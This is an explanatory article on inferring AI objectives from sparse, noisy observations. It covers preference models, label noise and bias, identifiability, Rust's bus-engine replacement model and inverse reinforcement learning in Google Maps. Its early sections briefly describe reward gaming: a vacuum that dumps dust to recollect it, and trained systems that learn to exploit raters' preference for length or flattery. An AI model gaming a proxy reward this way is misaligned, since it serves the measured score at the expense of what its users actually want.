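# Learning or evaluating AI objectives from sparse, noisy observations of complex systems

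## What it means to infer an objective from limited evidence

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer from data what an AI system should aim at. A programmer can give a chess program its aim directly by scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1, but nobody can write down such a score for most of what people want from machines. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the objective. An outsider sees traces of it in people's choices, ratings and corrections, and in how they keep their rooms. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, by Joar Skalse, points out that no type of data shows a reward function directly. Every method therefore has to assume some link between the data and the objective.

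A robot vacuum cleaner is enough to introduce the vocabulary. At any moment the machine is in some state: its position, the dust on each patch of floor, the cat asleep by the door. It has a few actions, and each action leads to a new state with certain probabilities, because wheels slip and cats move. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, standing for how desirable it is. A *policy* is the rule that fixes which action the vacuum takes in each state, or with what probability. States, actions, chances of moving between states and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward,

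$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The owner wants a clean floor and an unharmed cat. The manufacturer can measure how much dust the vacuum collects, and rewards it for that. This amount is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites a textbook example in which a vacuum raises its score by dumping its dust and collecting it again.

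### From choices to numbers

Most methods treat a trace of what someone wants as a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how far this idea stretches: a person picks one option from a set, and the pick is approximately the best one by that person's own reward function. "Approximately" has a standard formula, the *Boltzmann choice rule*. The probability of choosing option c is

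$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The number β measures how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With only two options, A and B, the rule reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B)))}.$$

With β = 1 (unit noise), people choose A about 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than B. They choose it about 88% of the time if the gap is 2, and about 95% if the gap is 3.

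Inference uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the objective from the choices. Suppose the owner watches recordings of a fast run that bumps the furniture and a careful run that doesn't, then chooses between them. An analyst starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the careful run is worth 1 more or that the fast run is. Each time the owner chooses the careful run, the odds of the first hypothesis are multiplied by e, about 2.7. One such choice raises its probability from 50% to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. A choice of the fast run divides the odds by the same factor, so the rule can handle inconsistent choices.

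The kinds of evidence that Jeon and colleagues fit into this scheme differ mainly in what the person could have done instead.

| Evidence | What the person chose | The alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One of two behaviours on show | The other behaviour |
| Demonstration | One way of doing the task | Every other way of doing it |
| Physical correction | One push on the robot | Every other possible push |
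| Switching off | Stopping the robot | Letting it carry on |
| Instruction | One phrase | Other phrases |
| Hand-written reward | One proxy reward | Other rewards the designer could have written |
| State of a room | The state people left it in | Other states they could have left it in |

Learning an objective from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). The analyst knows the alternatives only when the evidence is a comparison. With other kinds of evidence, the analyst has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

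### Four defects of evidence

Suppose the vacuum's owner compares only twelve pairs of runs, so the evidence is *sparse*. It is also *uneven* because all the runs took place on weekday mornings, when the cat is outdoors, so some situations never appear. It is *noisy* because the owner occasionally taps the wrong button. It is *biased* because the owner watches the recordings at night and tends to prefer the quieter run, regardless of how clean it left the floor.

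Collecting more data fixes sparsity, and the amount needed can be estimated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the classical result for the Bradley–Terry model that the error in the estimated scores shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the true gap between two runs is 1, a hundred comparisons of that pair give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 0.23. Halving that error takes four hundred comparisons.

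More data also reduces the effect of noise, provided the errors are random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 comparison labels, in which random choice under the Bradley–Terry model had changed 33.6% of the labels. The trend was the same as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser and more samples may be needed before the noise averages out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how the accuracy of a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, falls as random labels replace real ones in training. On a benchmark where guessing scores about 0.5, accuracy was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters and 0.532 with all of them.

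When evidence is uneven, the value of more observations depends on which situations they cover. Ten thousand more weekday mornings would add nothing about the cat, but one afternoon with the cat indoors might add a good deal.

Bias is the defect that volume leaves alone. The cleanest demonstration comes from opinion polling. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined two very large surveys from 2021, one of them with about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May that survey put uptake at 70% when the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A poll with about 1,000 respondents per wave tracked the official figures well. The arithmetic is short:

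$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A bigger sample reduces the variance of an estimate but not its bias. In an exchange published as *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), Kuriwaki said the large surveys were as accurate as a simple random sample of 10 people. The comparison is sound, because a random sample of 10 typically misses a true value of 53% by about 16 percentage points.

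The same split appears in the training of language models, where developers often supplement a few human labels with many cheap ones from another AI. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, worked out the error this puts into each training step. With n human labels alone the mean squared error is σ²/n. With N AI labels alone it is B² + σ_f²/N, where B is the AI labeller's bias and the two σ² terms are the variances of a single label's contribution. Suppose both variances are 1 and B is 0.1. A hundred human labels then give an error of 0.01, and no quantity of AI labels can beat that. The remedy in *ABC-Align* is to use both, and to correct the AI labels by a fraction

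$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

of the difference that the human labels reveal, where S is the part of the human labels' variance that the AI labels don't account for. An AI labeller with little bias needs almost no correction, and a badly biased one needs nearly all of it.

In practice, the line between noise and bias is unclear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts under strain. Shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference average out as noise, but if many raters work under the same conditions for months and lean the same way, averaging does not remove the lean. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not measure the effect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) adds that disagreement tends to be concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts.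 Experiments that flip labels uniformly at random therefore probably make the methods they test look better than they are.

Some systematic errors do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a consistent shift in the ratings barely changed accuracy, presumably because a rater who rates every answer too generously still ranks them in nearly the same order. Errors are dangerous when they correlate with a feature of the content, such as length or flattery, because a system can learn to produce more of it.

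### Estimation error, identifiability and misspecification

Sparse and noisy data lead to *estimation error*, the difference between the objective inferred from a finite sample and the one that would be inferred from unlimited data of the same kind. Even unlimited data may fit several objectives, in which case the true objective is not *identifiable*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this by treating a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to data. If the true reward is R\*, a learner may infer any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*).

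Comparisons between runs can leave the reward function ambiguous. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every run's reward leaves every prediction unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless when picking the best run, but it matters when deciding whether to run the vacuum at all, unless not running it was among the options compared. Uneven evidence also creates ambiguity, since a record with no cat in it is consistent with any reward for startling the cat. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the same observed behaviour can fit many reward functions.

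*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed way the data arose and the real one. An analyst who assumes that the owner judges only cleaning will conclude that the quiet runs cleaned better, and more comparisons will only make the analyst more confident in that mistake. An analyst who knew about the late-night viewing could add a term for loudness and estimate the bias. Even random error can cause misspecification if the model leaves it out. If 20% of the choices in the earlier example are flipped, the better run wins 64% of the time instead of 73%. A model that ignores the flips still ranks the runs correctly, but it estimates the gap between them as 0.57 instead of 1.

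*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the two problems apart, and gives exact conditions on how far real behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Estimation error and misspecification also separate cleanly in a bound that Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) prove in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. They study a learner that must guess at hidden facts, such as what a user intends, from surface signals. One part of its error vanishes as human comparisons accumulate. Another comes from mistakes in the learner's fixed model of the hidden facts, and further comparisons don't touch it. (A smaller contribution comes from a device that stabilises the fitting.)

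### Two methods that start from a single observation

Two early methods took sparsity to its limit. In *Inverse Reward Design*, from 2017, the single observation is the reward function that a designer wrote. Alice, the designer in the running example, expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward for those. The robot then meets lava. Taken literally, her reward has no objection to lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed to treat it as evidence of what she wanted, given the environment she had in mind. Their assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule with reward functions as the options:

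$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here r̃ is the reward Alice wrote, r\* is the one she meant, and ξ is the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment. She is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour there that scores well under r\*. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate r\*. The normalising constant is hard to compute because it depends on how well every other proxy would have done. The team approximated it either by sampling proxies or by treating Alice's proxy as a set of demonstrations.

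On a training map without lava, every possible reward for lava leads to the same behaviour, so when Alice doesn't mention lava, the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start. The robot then plans cautiously, maximising its worst-case reward across the plausible reward functions, and avoids the lava. In tests on maps with 5% lava, it mostly avoided the lava even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw features. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

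A robot this cautious would also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumed that rewards are weighted sums of features and that designers' mistakes are independent of one another, so it doesn't cover a designer who always errs in the same direction. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) eased the shortage of evidence by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treating each reward as another observation.

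Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer a person's preferences from a single observation of the room she has been acting in. Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle, and the vase is intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now. A plain-language account, *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), explains that the intact vase is evidence of a preference because keeping it intact takes effort, while dust on the vase is not, because it gathers whatever Alice wants.

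Formally, the method looks for the reward parameters θ that make the observed state s₀ most probable, summing over every past that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

In each imagined past, Alice chooses her actions according to a version of the Boltzmann choice rule. In small grid worlds, the resulting robot walked round the vase. When shown a basket of two apples and given no task, it picked apples, which rival methods that only penalise change did not do.

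The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have had no occasion to break it, so the intact vase was almost no evidence of whether she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken the vase. Its conclusions also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes that she had 100 time steps and gathered only two apples, it concludes that she hardly cares about apples.

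This earlier work relied on known physics and hand-coded features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a skill in simulated robots from a single state.

### Learning an objective and measuring against one

Learning an objective produces a reward function or a policy, while evaluation estimates how well a finished system does by the true objective. The evaluator cannot observe that objective either, and works from a sample of test questions, graders' judgments or old records. A test of 100 questions with a pass rate near one half has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Its questions may also miss the situations that matter, and its graders may make random errors or favour long answers. Learning and evaluation often use the same data. Liu and colleagues note that the same paired comparisons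 are used both to train language models and to produce public rankings that compare models' answers.

An error in the inferred objective distorts one estimate in an evaluation, but in learning it changes the system's behaviour, because training moves the policy towards outputs that the learned reward overrates, including kinds of output that were rare or absent in the original data. Liu and colleagues conclude that good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour after training. If raters with the same preference for long answers supply both the training labels and the test labels, the trained system will write longer answers and score higher on the test.

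## Recorded choices: a bus depot's engine replacements and drivers' routes

An analyst studying a demonstration usually has to guess what else the person could have done, but at a bus depot the options are easy to identify. Each month Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, either kept a bus's engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, tried to infer from those decisions what Zurcher thought an ageing engine cost him, including costs that don't appear in a ledger, such as losing passengers after a breakdown. Economists call this kind of model *dynamic discrete choice*. It developed separately from inverse reinforcement learning, but the two share their mathematics.

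### Sixty replacements

Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and a repair diary for 162 buses. The records cover December 1974 to May 1985 and include 124 engine replacements. On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after about 216,000 miles and 68 months. Rust fitted his model to the 104 newest buses, because he had replacement prices for them and their monthly mileages were fairly uniform. The data for these buses covered 8,156 bus-months and included 60 replacements, so more than 99% of the observations were months without a replacement.

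The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement, which he divided into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. The two actions are to keep the engine or replace it, and the rewards are costs with a minus sign:

$$r(x, \text{keep}) = -c(x), \qquad r(x, \text{replace}) = -RC - c(0).$$

RC is the cost of a replacement. The running cost c(x) combines maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's own sense of what breakdowns cost, because Rust had no separate figures for them. In the simplest version, c(x) = 0.001·θ·x, where x is the bin number, so the running cost of a new engine is set to zero and c(x) measures only the increase with mileage. In the pooled data, a bus stayed in its bin with probability 0.349 each month, moved up one bin with probability 0.639 and moved up two with probability 0.012.

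Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,000 to 387,000 miles. If he had considered only mileage, the best policy would have been to replace every engine at the same mileage. Rust's explanation was that Zurcher also knew things the odometer doesn't show, such as that a part had failed, a driver had reported that the bus ran well, or the service bays were full. Rust included these unseen factors in the decision itself, because adding a random error to the threshold rule afterwards would have meant that Zurcher optimised carefully and then departed from his own optimum at random.

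### The rule for a chain of choices

Call the unseen factors shocks. Each month action a brings r(s,a) + ε(a), where Zurcher knows ε(a) and the analyst doesn't. The long-run value of an action, leaving out this month's shock, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

V(s′) is the expected value of arriving in state s′ before that month's shocks are known. Zurcher takes the action with the larger Q(s,a) + ε(a), so V(s) is the average of that maximum. For most distributions the average has no neat formula. Rust assumed that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right-hand tail. With the mean set to zero, the probability that Q(s,a) + ε(a) falls below some number z is

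$$\exp\!\big(-e^{-(z - Q(s,a) + k)}\big), \qquad k \approx 0.577.$$

The largest of several such quantities falls below z only if all of them do, so the probabilities multiply:

$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(z-Q(s,a)+k)}\big) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-(z+k)} \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is another Gumbel distribution, and its mean is

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

This is the *log-sum-exp* value. It behaves like a softened maximum. When two actions both have a Q of 0, V is 0.69, because the shocks give Zurcher something to choose between. When one action lags by 5, V exceeds the better Q by only 0.007. Putting this V into the definition of Q gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

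$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a').$$

The same distribution gives the probability that action a comes out on top, known as the *softmax* policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')} = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

This is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1 and long-run value in place of immediate reward. If the shocks had scale σ, β would be 1/σ.

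The equation has exactly one solution, and applying the equation repeatedly to any starting guess converges to it. If two guesses at Q differ by at most δ everywhere, their log-sum-exp values also differ by at most δ. The equation multiplies those values by γ, which is less than 1, so the updated guesses differ by at most γδ.

Rust first estimated the monthly mileage probabilities from the odometer readings. He then estimated RC and θ with the *nested fixed point algorithm*. For each trial pair of values, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, which gives the probability of a replacement at every mileage. The likelihood of the pair is the product of the probabilities of all the decisions Zurcher made. An outer loop adjusts RC and θ to raise this likelihood. On an IBM PC, one solution of the equation took about a minute, and one pass over the full data set took about four minutes.

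### What an old engine cost

The raw estimates are in units of the shocks' scale. Converting them into money requires information beyond behaviour, in this case the workshop's price for a replacement. Rust's estimates with γ fixed at 0.9999 a month, and their conversion, are as follows.

| Buses | RC (standard error) | θ (standard error) | Actual price | Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
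| Models of 1979–83 | 11.73 (2.60) | 4.83 (1.79) | $9,499 | $3.91 |
| Models of 1975 | 10.08 (1.58) | 2.29 (0.64) | $7,513 | $1.71 |
| All 104 | 9.76 (1.23) | 2.63 (0.62) | $8,062 | $2.17 |

Engines for the newer buses cost about a quarter more, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles sooner on average. That would make sense if the newer buses' running costs rose faster, and by the model's estimate they rose more than twice as fast.

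The estimates are imprecise, as expected with 60 events. The standard error on θ is between a quarter and two fifths of the estimate. The data also could not determine the shape of the cost curve. Rust tried linear, square-root, cubic and other forms, and his tests rejected none of them. He chose the linear and square-root forms partly on judgement. No engine in the records ran beyond 390,000 miles, so the model's predictions for higher mileages come from the assumed curve.

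A more serious worry is the assumption that each month's shocks are independent of the previous month's. An engine in poor condition in March is probably still in poor condition in April. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) found that mileage on the 1975 buses was strongly correlated from month to month, which suggests a lasting condition that Zurcher could sense but the odometer could not show. When the model includes a hidden condition, either good or bad, the estimated monthly maintenance cost at 300,000 miles is about $28 for an engine in good condition and $120 for one in bad condition. Rust's linear estimate for the same buses is about $103 for every engine at that mileage. More bus-months of data would make that single estimate more precise but would not show that it covers engines in both conditions.

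All of this also assumes that Zurcher chose nearly optimally given what he knew. That is more plausible for him than for most people, because he had worked in bus maintenance for more than 20 years.

### Unseen reasons or a taste for randomness

Machine-learning researchers reached the same equations from another direction. Their agent has no private information. In each state it picks a probability q(a) for every action, and on top of the expected reward it receives a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to the entropy of its choice:

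$$\max_q \; \sum_a q(a)\, Q(s,a) + H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_a q(a) \log q(a).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0, where η is the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax policy. Substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σ exp Q(s,a), the log-sum-exp value. Since V and the policy are the same in both models, the soft Bellman equation follows too. Kang (2026) proves the equivalence in full in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Because the policies are the same, we cannot tell from a record of states and actions, however long, whether an agent has hidden reasons or likes to randomise.

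The entropy bonus is the average value of the shocks. When Zurcher takes an action that has probability π(a|s), the shock in its favour averages −log π(a|s). If he makes a replacement that has a 1% probability under the model, the unobserved reasons for it are worth about 4.6 units on average. Averaging −log π(a|s) over the actions, weighted by how often he takes them, gives exactly H.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy as such, and which explanation is right matters once someone builds a machine from the result. If the shocks are real, Zurcher's irregular timing reflected good judgement about particular engines. A program that copied the irregularity by drawing random numbers would match his statistics without using that judgement.

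### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Suppose the analyst had unlimited records and knew the exact probability of every action in every state. The reward would still not be identifiable. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s).$$

Changing a reward in this way is called *potential shaping*, and h is the potential. The new reward produces the same behaviour as the old one. To see this, try Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − h(s) as the solution under r′. The log-sum-exp then gives V′(s) = V(s) − h(s), and the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

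$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] = Q(s,a) - h(s).$$

So the guess is the equation's only solution. In each state, every action's value falls by the same amount h(s), which cancels in the softmax.

The converse holds as well. The softmax formula says that log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so any reward that yields the policy π must satisfy

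$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

If two rewards have the same policy, subtracting their versions of this equation cancels the log π terms and leaves potential shaping with h = V − V′. Behaviour therefore determines the reward only up to shaping, which leaves one number per state free. Without assumptions about costs, Rust's setting would have 180 unknown rewards (two actions in each of 90 bins) and only 90 replacement probabilities from which to infer them.

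A depot with two kinds of engine, new and old, shows how different the rewards can look. A bus has an old engine next month if the depot keeps its current one, and a new engine if the depot replaces it. Let γ = 0.9, h(new) = 0 and h(old) = −10.

| State and action | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, keep | Old | 0 | −9 |
| New, replace | New | −2 | −2 |
| Old, keep | Old | −1 | 0 |
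| Old, replace | New | −2 | 8 |

Under the true reward, running an old engine and replacing an engine both cost money. Under the shaped reward, running an old engine is free and replacing it earns a large payment. Both rewards give the same policy. If the engine starts new, keeping it forever is worth −9 under either reward, and replacing it every month is worth −20. If it starts old, every course of action is worth 10 more under the shaped reward, so the comparison between actions doesn't change.

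The two rewards can produce different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose an additive stops new engines from ageing, so that keeping a new engine leaves it new. Keeping and replacing then both result in a new engine, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. An agent with the true reward keeps a new engine with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, while an agent with the shaped reward keeps it less than 0.1% of the time and so replaces a new engine nearly every month. Anyone who fits a reward to predict behaviour after a change, or to train a machine for a new setting, has to deal with this ambiguity.

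### Anchors and changes of scene

One remedy is to know the reward of one action in every state, called the *anchor action*. In the two-state depot, suppose the analyst knows that a replacement always costs 2. Any shaping would have to leave that figure alone in both states, so 0.9·h(new) − h(new) = 0 and 0.9·h(new) − h(old) = 0. The only solution is h = 0. In general, if aₛ is the anchor action in state s, the softmax formula turns into a set of linear equations for V:

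$$V(s) = r(s, a_s) - \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a_s)\, V(s').$$

Solving them and substituting V into the formula for r(s,a) gives every remaining reward.

Rust's assumptions have the same effect in a slightly different way. He didn't know RC, but he assumed that it is the same at every mileage and that every replacement resets the mileage to zero. Together, these assumptions force h to be constant across states, and the convention c(0) = 0 makes that constant zero.

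Observed behaviour cannot reveal a wrong anchor because, as Rawat and Rust point out, a wrong anchor still fits it perfectly. Even setting r(s,a) = log π(a|s) reproduces any policy exactly, and this reward is the true one shaped by its own value function. The error appears only in predictions about changed conditions. Some of these predictions are the same whichever anchor is used, but the analyst has to show which.

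The other remedy is to watch the same person under different dynamics. If the analyst sees Zurcher both before and after the additive arrives, the shaped reward in the table fails because he still keeps his new engines. Together, the two sets of equations for the depot allow only constant potentials, which shift every reward by the same amount. A 2021 theorem by Cao and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, proves the general result that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the reward up to a constant.

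### Why analysts assume the discount factor

So far we have treated γ as known. We have to, because for any policy and any γ, the formula for r(s,a) gives rewards that fit. For example, an impatient manager can behave identically to a patient one whose running costs rise more slowly.

Rust's figures show the size of the effect. He fitted the model both with γ = 0.9999, which describes a manager who cares about the distant future, and with γ = 0, which describes one who looks only at the current month. The second manager would replace an engine only if that saved him money immediately, so the model can explain his replacements only if running costs are very high. Converted to dollars with the pooled replacement price, the extra cost of running a bus at 200,000 miles, compared with one with a new engine, is about $87 a month in the far-sighted model and about $3,100 a month in the short-sighted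 one.

Rust's test rejected the short-sighted model, with a p-value below 0.001 across all 104 buses. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, resolved discrepancies in how the archived data had been processed, re-estimated the models and found practically the same p-values. But the test assumed that costs rise linearly. When Rust allowed a cubic cost curve, the two models fit almost equally well, with a log-likelihood of −296.5 for the far-sighted model and −296.4 for the short-sighted one. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends largely on the assumption of linear costs. Theorists have shown that γ can be identified with suitable restrictions on rewards, or by observing experts who plan over different horizons. Most applied work has neither, and sets γ without estimating it from the data.

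### Drivers' routes

A driver makes a choice at every junction, and GPS on a fleet of vehicles records millions of these choices. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues introduced *maximum-entropy IRL* and applied it to GPS traces from taxis. In their model, the state is the driver's current road segment, an action is a turn onto the next segment, and the trip ends at the destination. Each turn always leads to the same segment, and rewards are not discounted.

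With those simplifications the soft Bellman equation yields a rule for whole routes. Along a route each turn has log-probability r + V(next segment) − V(this segment). When these are added up, the V terms in the middle cancel, and since V is zero at the destination,

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{\exp r(\text{route})}{\sum_{\text{all routes}} \exp r(\text{route}')}.$$

The reward of a route is the sum over its segments. In the linear version it equals θ·f(route), where f counts features such as minutes, kilometres of unpaved road and turns, and θ holds their weights. The log-likelihood of one observed route is θ·f(route) minus the logarithm of the denominator, and its derivative with respect to θ is

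$$f(\text{observed route}) - \sum_{\text{all routes}} P(\text{route}')\, f(\text{route}').$$

Learning therefore compares observed feature counts with the counts the model predicts. Suppose two routes join the same places, one with a single turn and one with five, and 70% of drivers take the first. Drivers then average 2.2 turns. A model that gives turns no weight splits the traffic evenly and predicts 3, so the gradient is −0.8, which lowers the weight. The weight settles at about −0.21 per turn, where the model also predicts 2.2. But if the first route takes two minutes longer, these choices determine only a combination of the weights on turns and travel time. Estimating each weight separately requires data from trips between other places.

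A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation backwards from the destination, then sends imaginary traffic forwards from the origin to count how often it crosses each segment. Longer routes, including ones that go round in circles, are individually less probable but far more numerous. If the penalty for driving each segment is too small, their number outweighs their lower probability, and the method fails because the sum in the denominator becomes infinite.

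Drivers' routes allow an almost literal example of potential shaping, with altitude as the potential. If drivers received an extra reward for every metre they climbed and an equal penalty for every metre they descended, none would change route, because all routes between two addresses have the same net climb. Observing trips to more destinations wouldn't reveal the difference, however many were added. This is harmless for recommending routes, but it matters to anyone who wants to read the learned rewards as a list of what drivers care about.

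Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, trace the same recursion in transport research, where it is called *recursive logit*. They also warn that assuming independent shocks works poorly when routes overlap. If three routes are equally good but two of them differ only in which side of one block they pass, the rule gives each a third of the traffic, although most people would treat the two similar routes as one and split accordingly.

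### Google Maps

The largest published application is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The Google team trained on 110 million trips from two weeks of navigation, over a road graph with about 200 million states.

GPS points scatter around a car's true path, so the team first matched them to roads with a *hidden Markov model*. This model treats the sequence of road segments as hidden and the GPS points as noisy observations of it. A segment is plausible if it lies near the point and connects to the segments before and after, so one stray point next to a parallel street doesn't move the matched route there. The team also discarded trips with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length. If the matcher regularly confused a motorway with the road alongside it, drivers would still appear to prefer a road they hadn't taken.

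The final reward function adds a neural network to a separate adjustable number for every edge of the road graph, for 360 million parameters in all. It was compared with a baseline that picks the fastest route after applying hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of trips on which the model's best route exactly matched the one the person took rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which were tested in only nine metropolitan areas, the relative gain was 24.1%.

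Exact match counts a route as a miss if it differs by a single side street, and it exaggerates the change in what drivers see. The average overlap between recommended and driven routes rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. Neither figure measures whether drivers arrived sooner or were happier with the trip. The recorded drivers were also using navigation, and many were presumably following a route the app had suggested, so their trips partly reflect earlier recommendations.

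The tests in the nine areas show where the improvement came from.

| Method, driving in nine metropolitan areas | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL with a linear reward | 45.5% |
| IRL with one number per edge | 49.3% |
| IRL with a neural network and one number per edge | 50.3% |

The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less. With the richest reward, the team's new algorithm beat Ziebart's approach by about a quarter of a percentage point. The team calls its gains over the next-best IRL method statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, which most researchers would not accept as such. The new algorithm is at least quicker to train. It assumes that drivers weigh up all routes for the next ten steps and beyond that simply take the best one, and it trains 70% faster than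 the original. (Looking only one step ahead in this way gives a form of Bayesian IRL.)

The individual edge parameters partly correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a stretch that the map wrongly listed as drivable. Both corrections improve the directions, but neither reflects what drivers want. IRL fits behaviour by adjusting the reward, so an error elsewhere in the model ends up in the reward.

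Tran and colleagues conclude that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences, and that a reward that reproduces today's traffic may not predict how drivers respond to a toll or a closure. Congestion is part of the reason. When a bridge closes, other drivers also change routes, which changes everyone's travel times. A model of one driver's choices leaves out this effect.

### More data, and simpler rewards

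How quickly does the estimate improve as demonstrations accumulate? Earlier theory gave upper bounds on the excess loss that fell only with the square root of the number of demonstrations n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a faster rate for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. If some such reward really did generate the behaviour, and actions have certain outcomes, as turns on a road map do, then with a unit entropy bonus

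$$\text{squared error in the weights} \approx \frac{d}{n}.$$

The divergence between the learned and true distributions of trajectories shrinks at the same rate. No method can estimate the weights faster, apart from logarithmic factors. The error itself, rather than its square, follows the same square-root law as it does for comparisons.

The theorem measures error by weighting each combination of features by how much it affects behaviour. A combination that doesn't affect behaviour, such as the net climb of a route, doesn't count towards the error, and no amount of data can determine its effect on the reward. If no reward in the assumed class explains the behaviour, the estimate converges at a similar rate to the best-fitting reward in the class. When actions have uncertain outcomes, as a month's driving had in Madison, the objective that is easy to optimise may use the data less efficiently.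 Maximum likelihood, which Rust used, can stop at a local optimum because the problem is no longer convex. Whether any method is both efficient and tractable is an open question.

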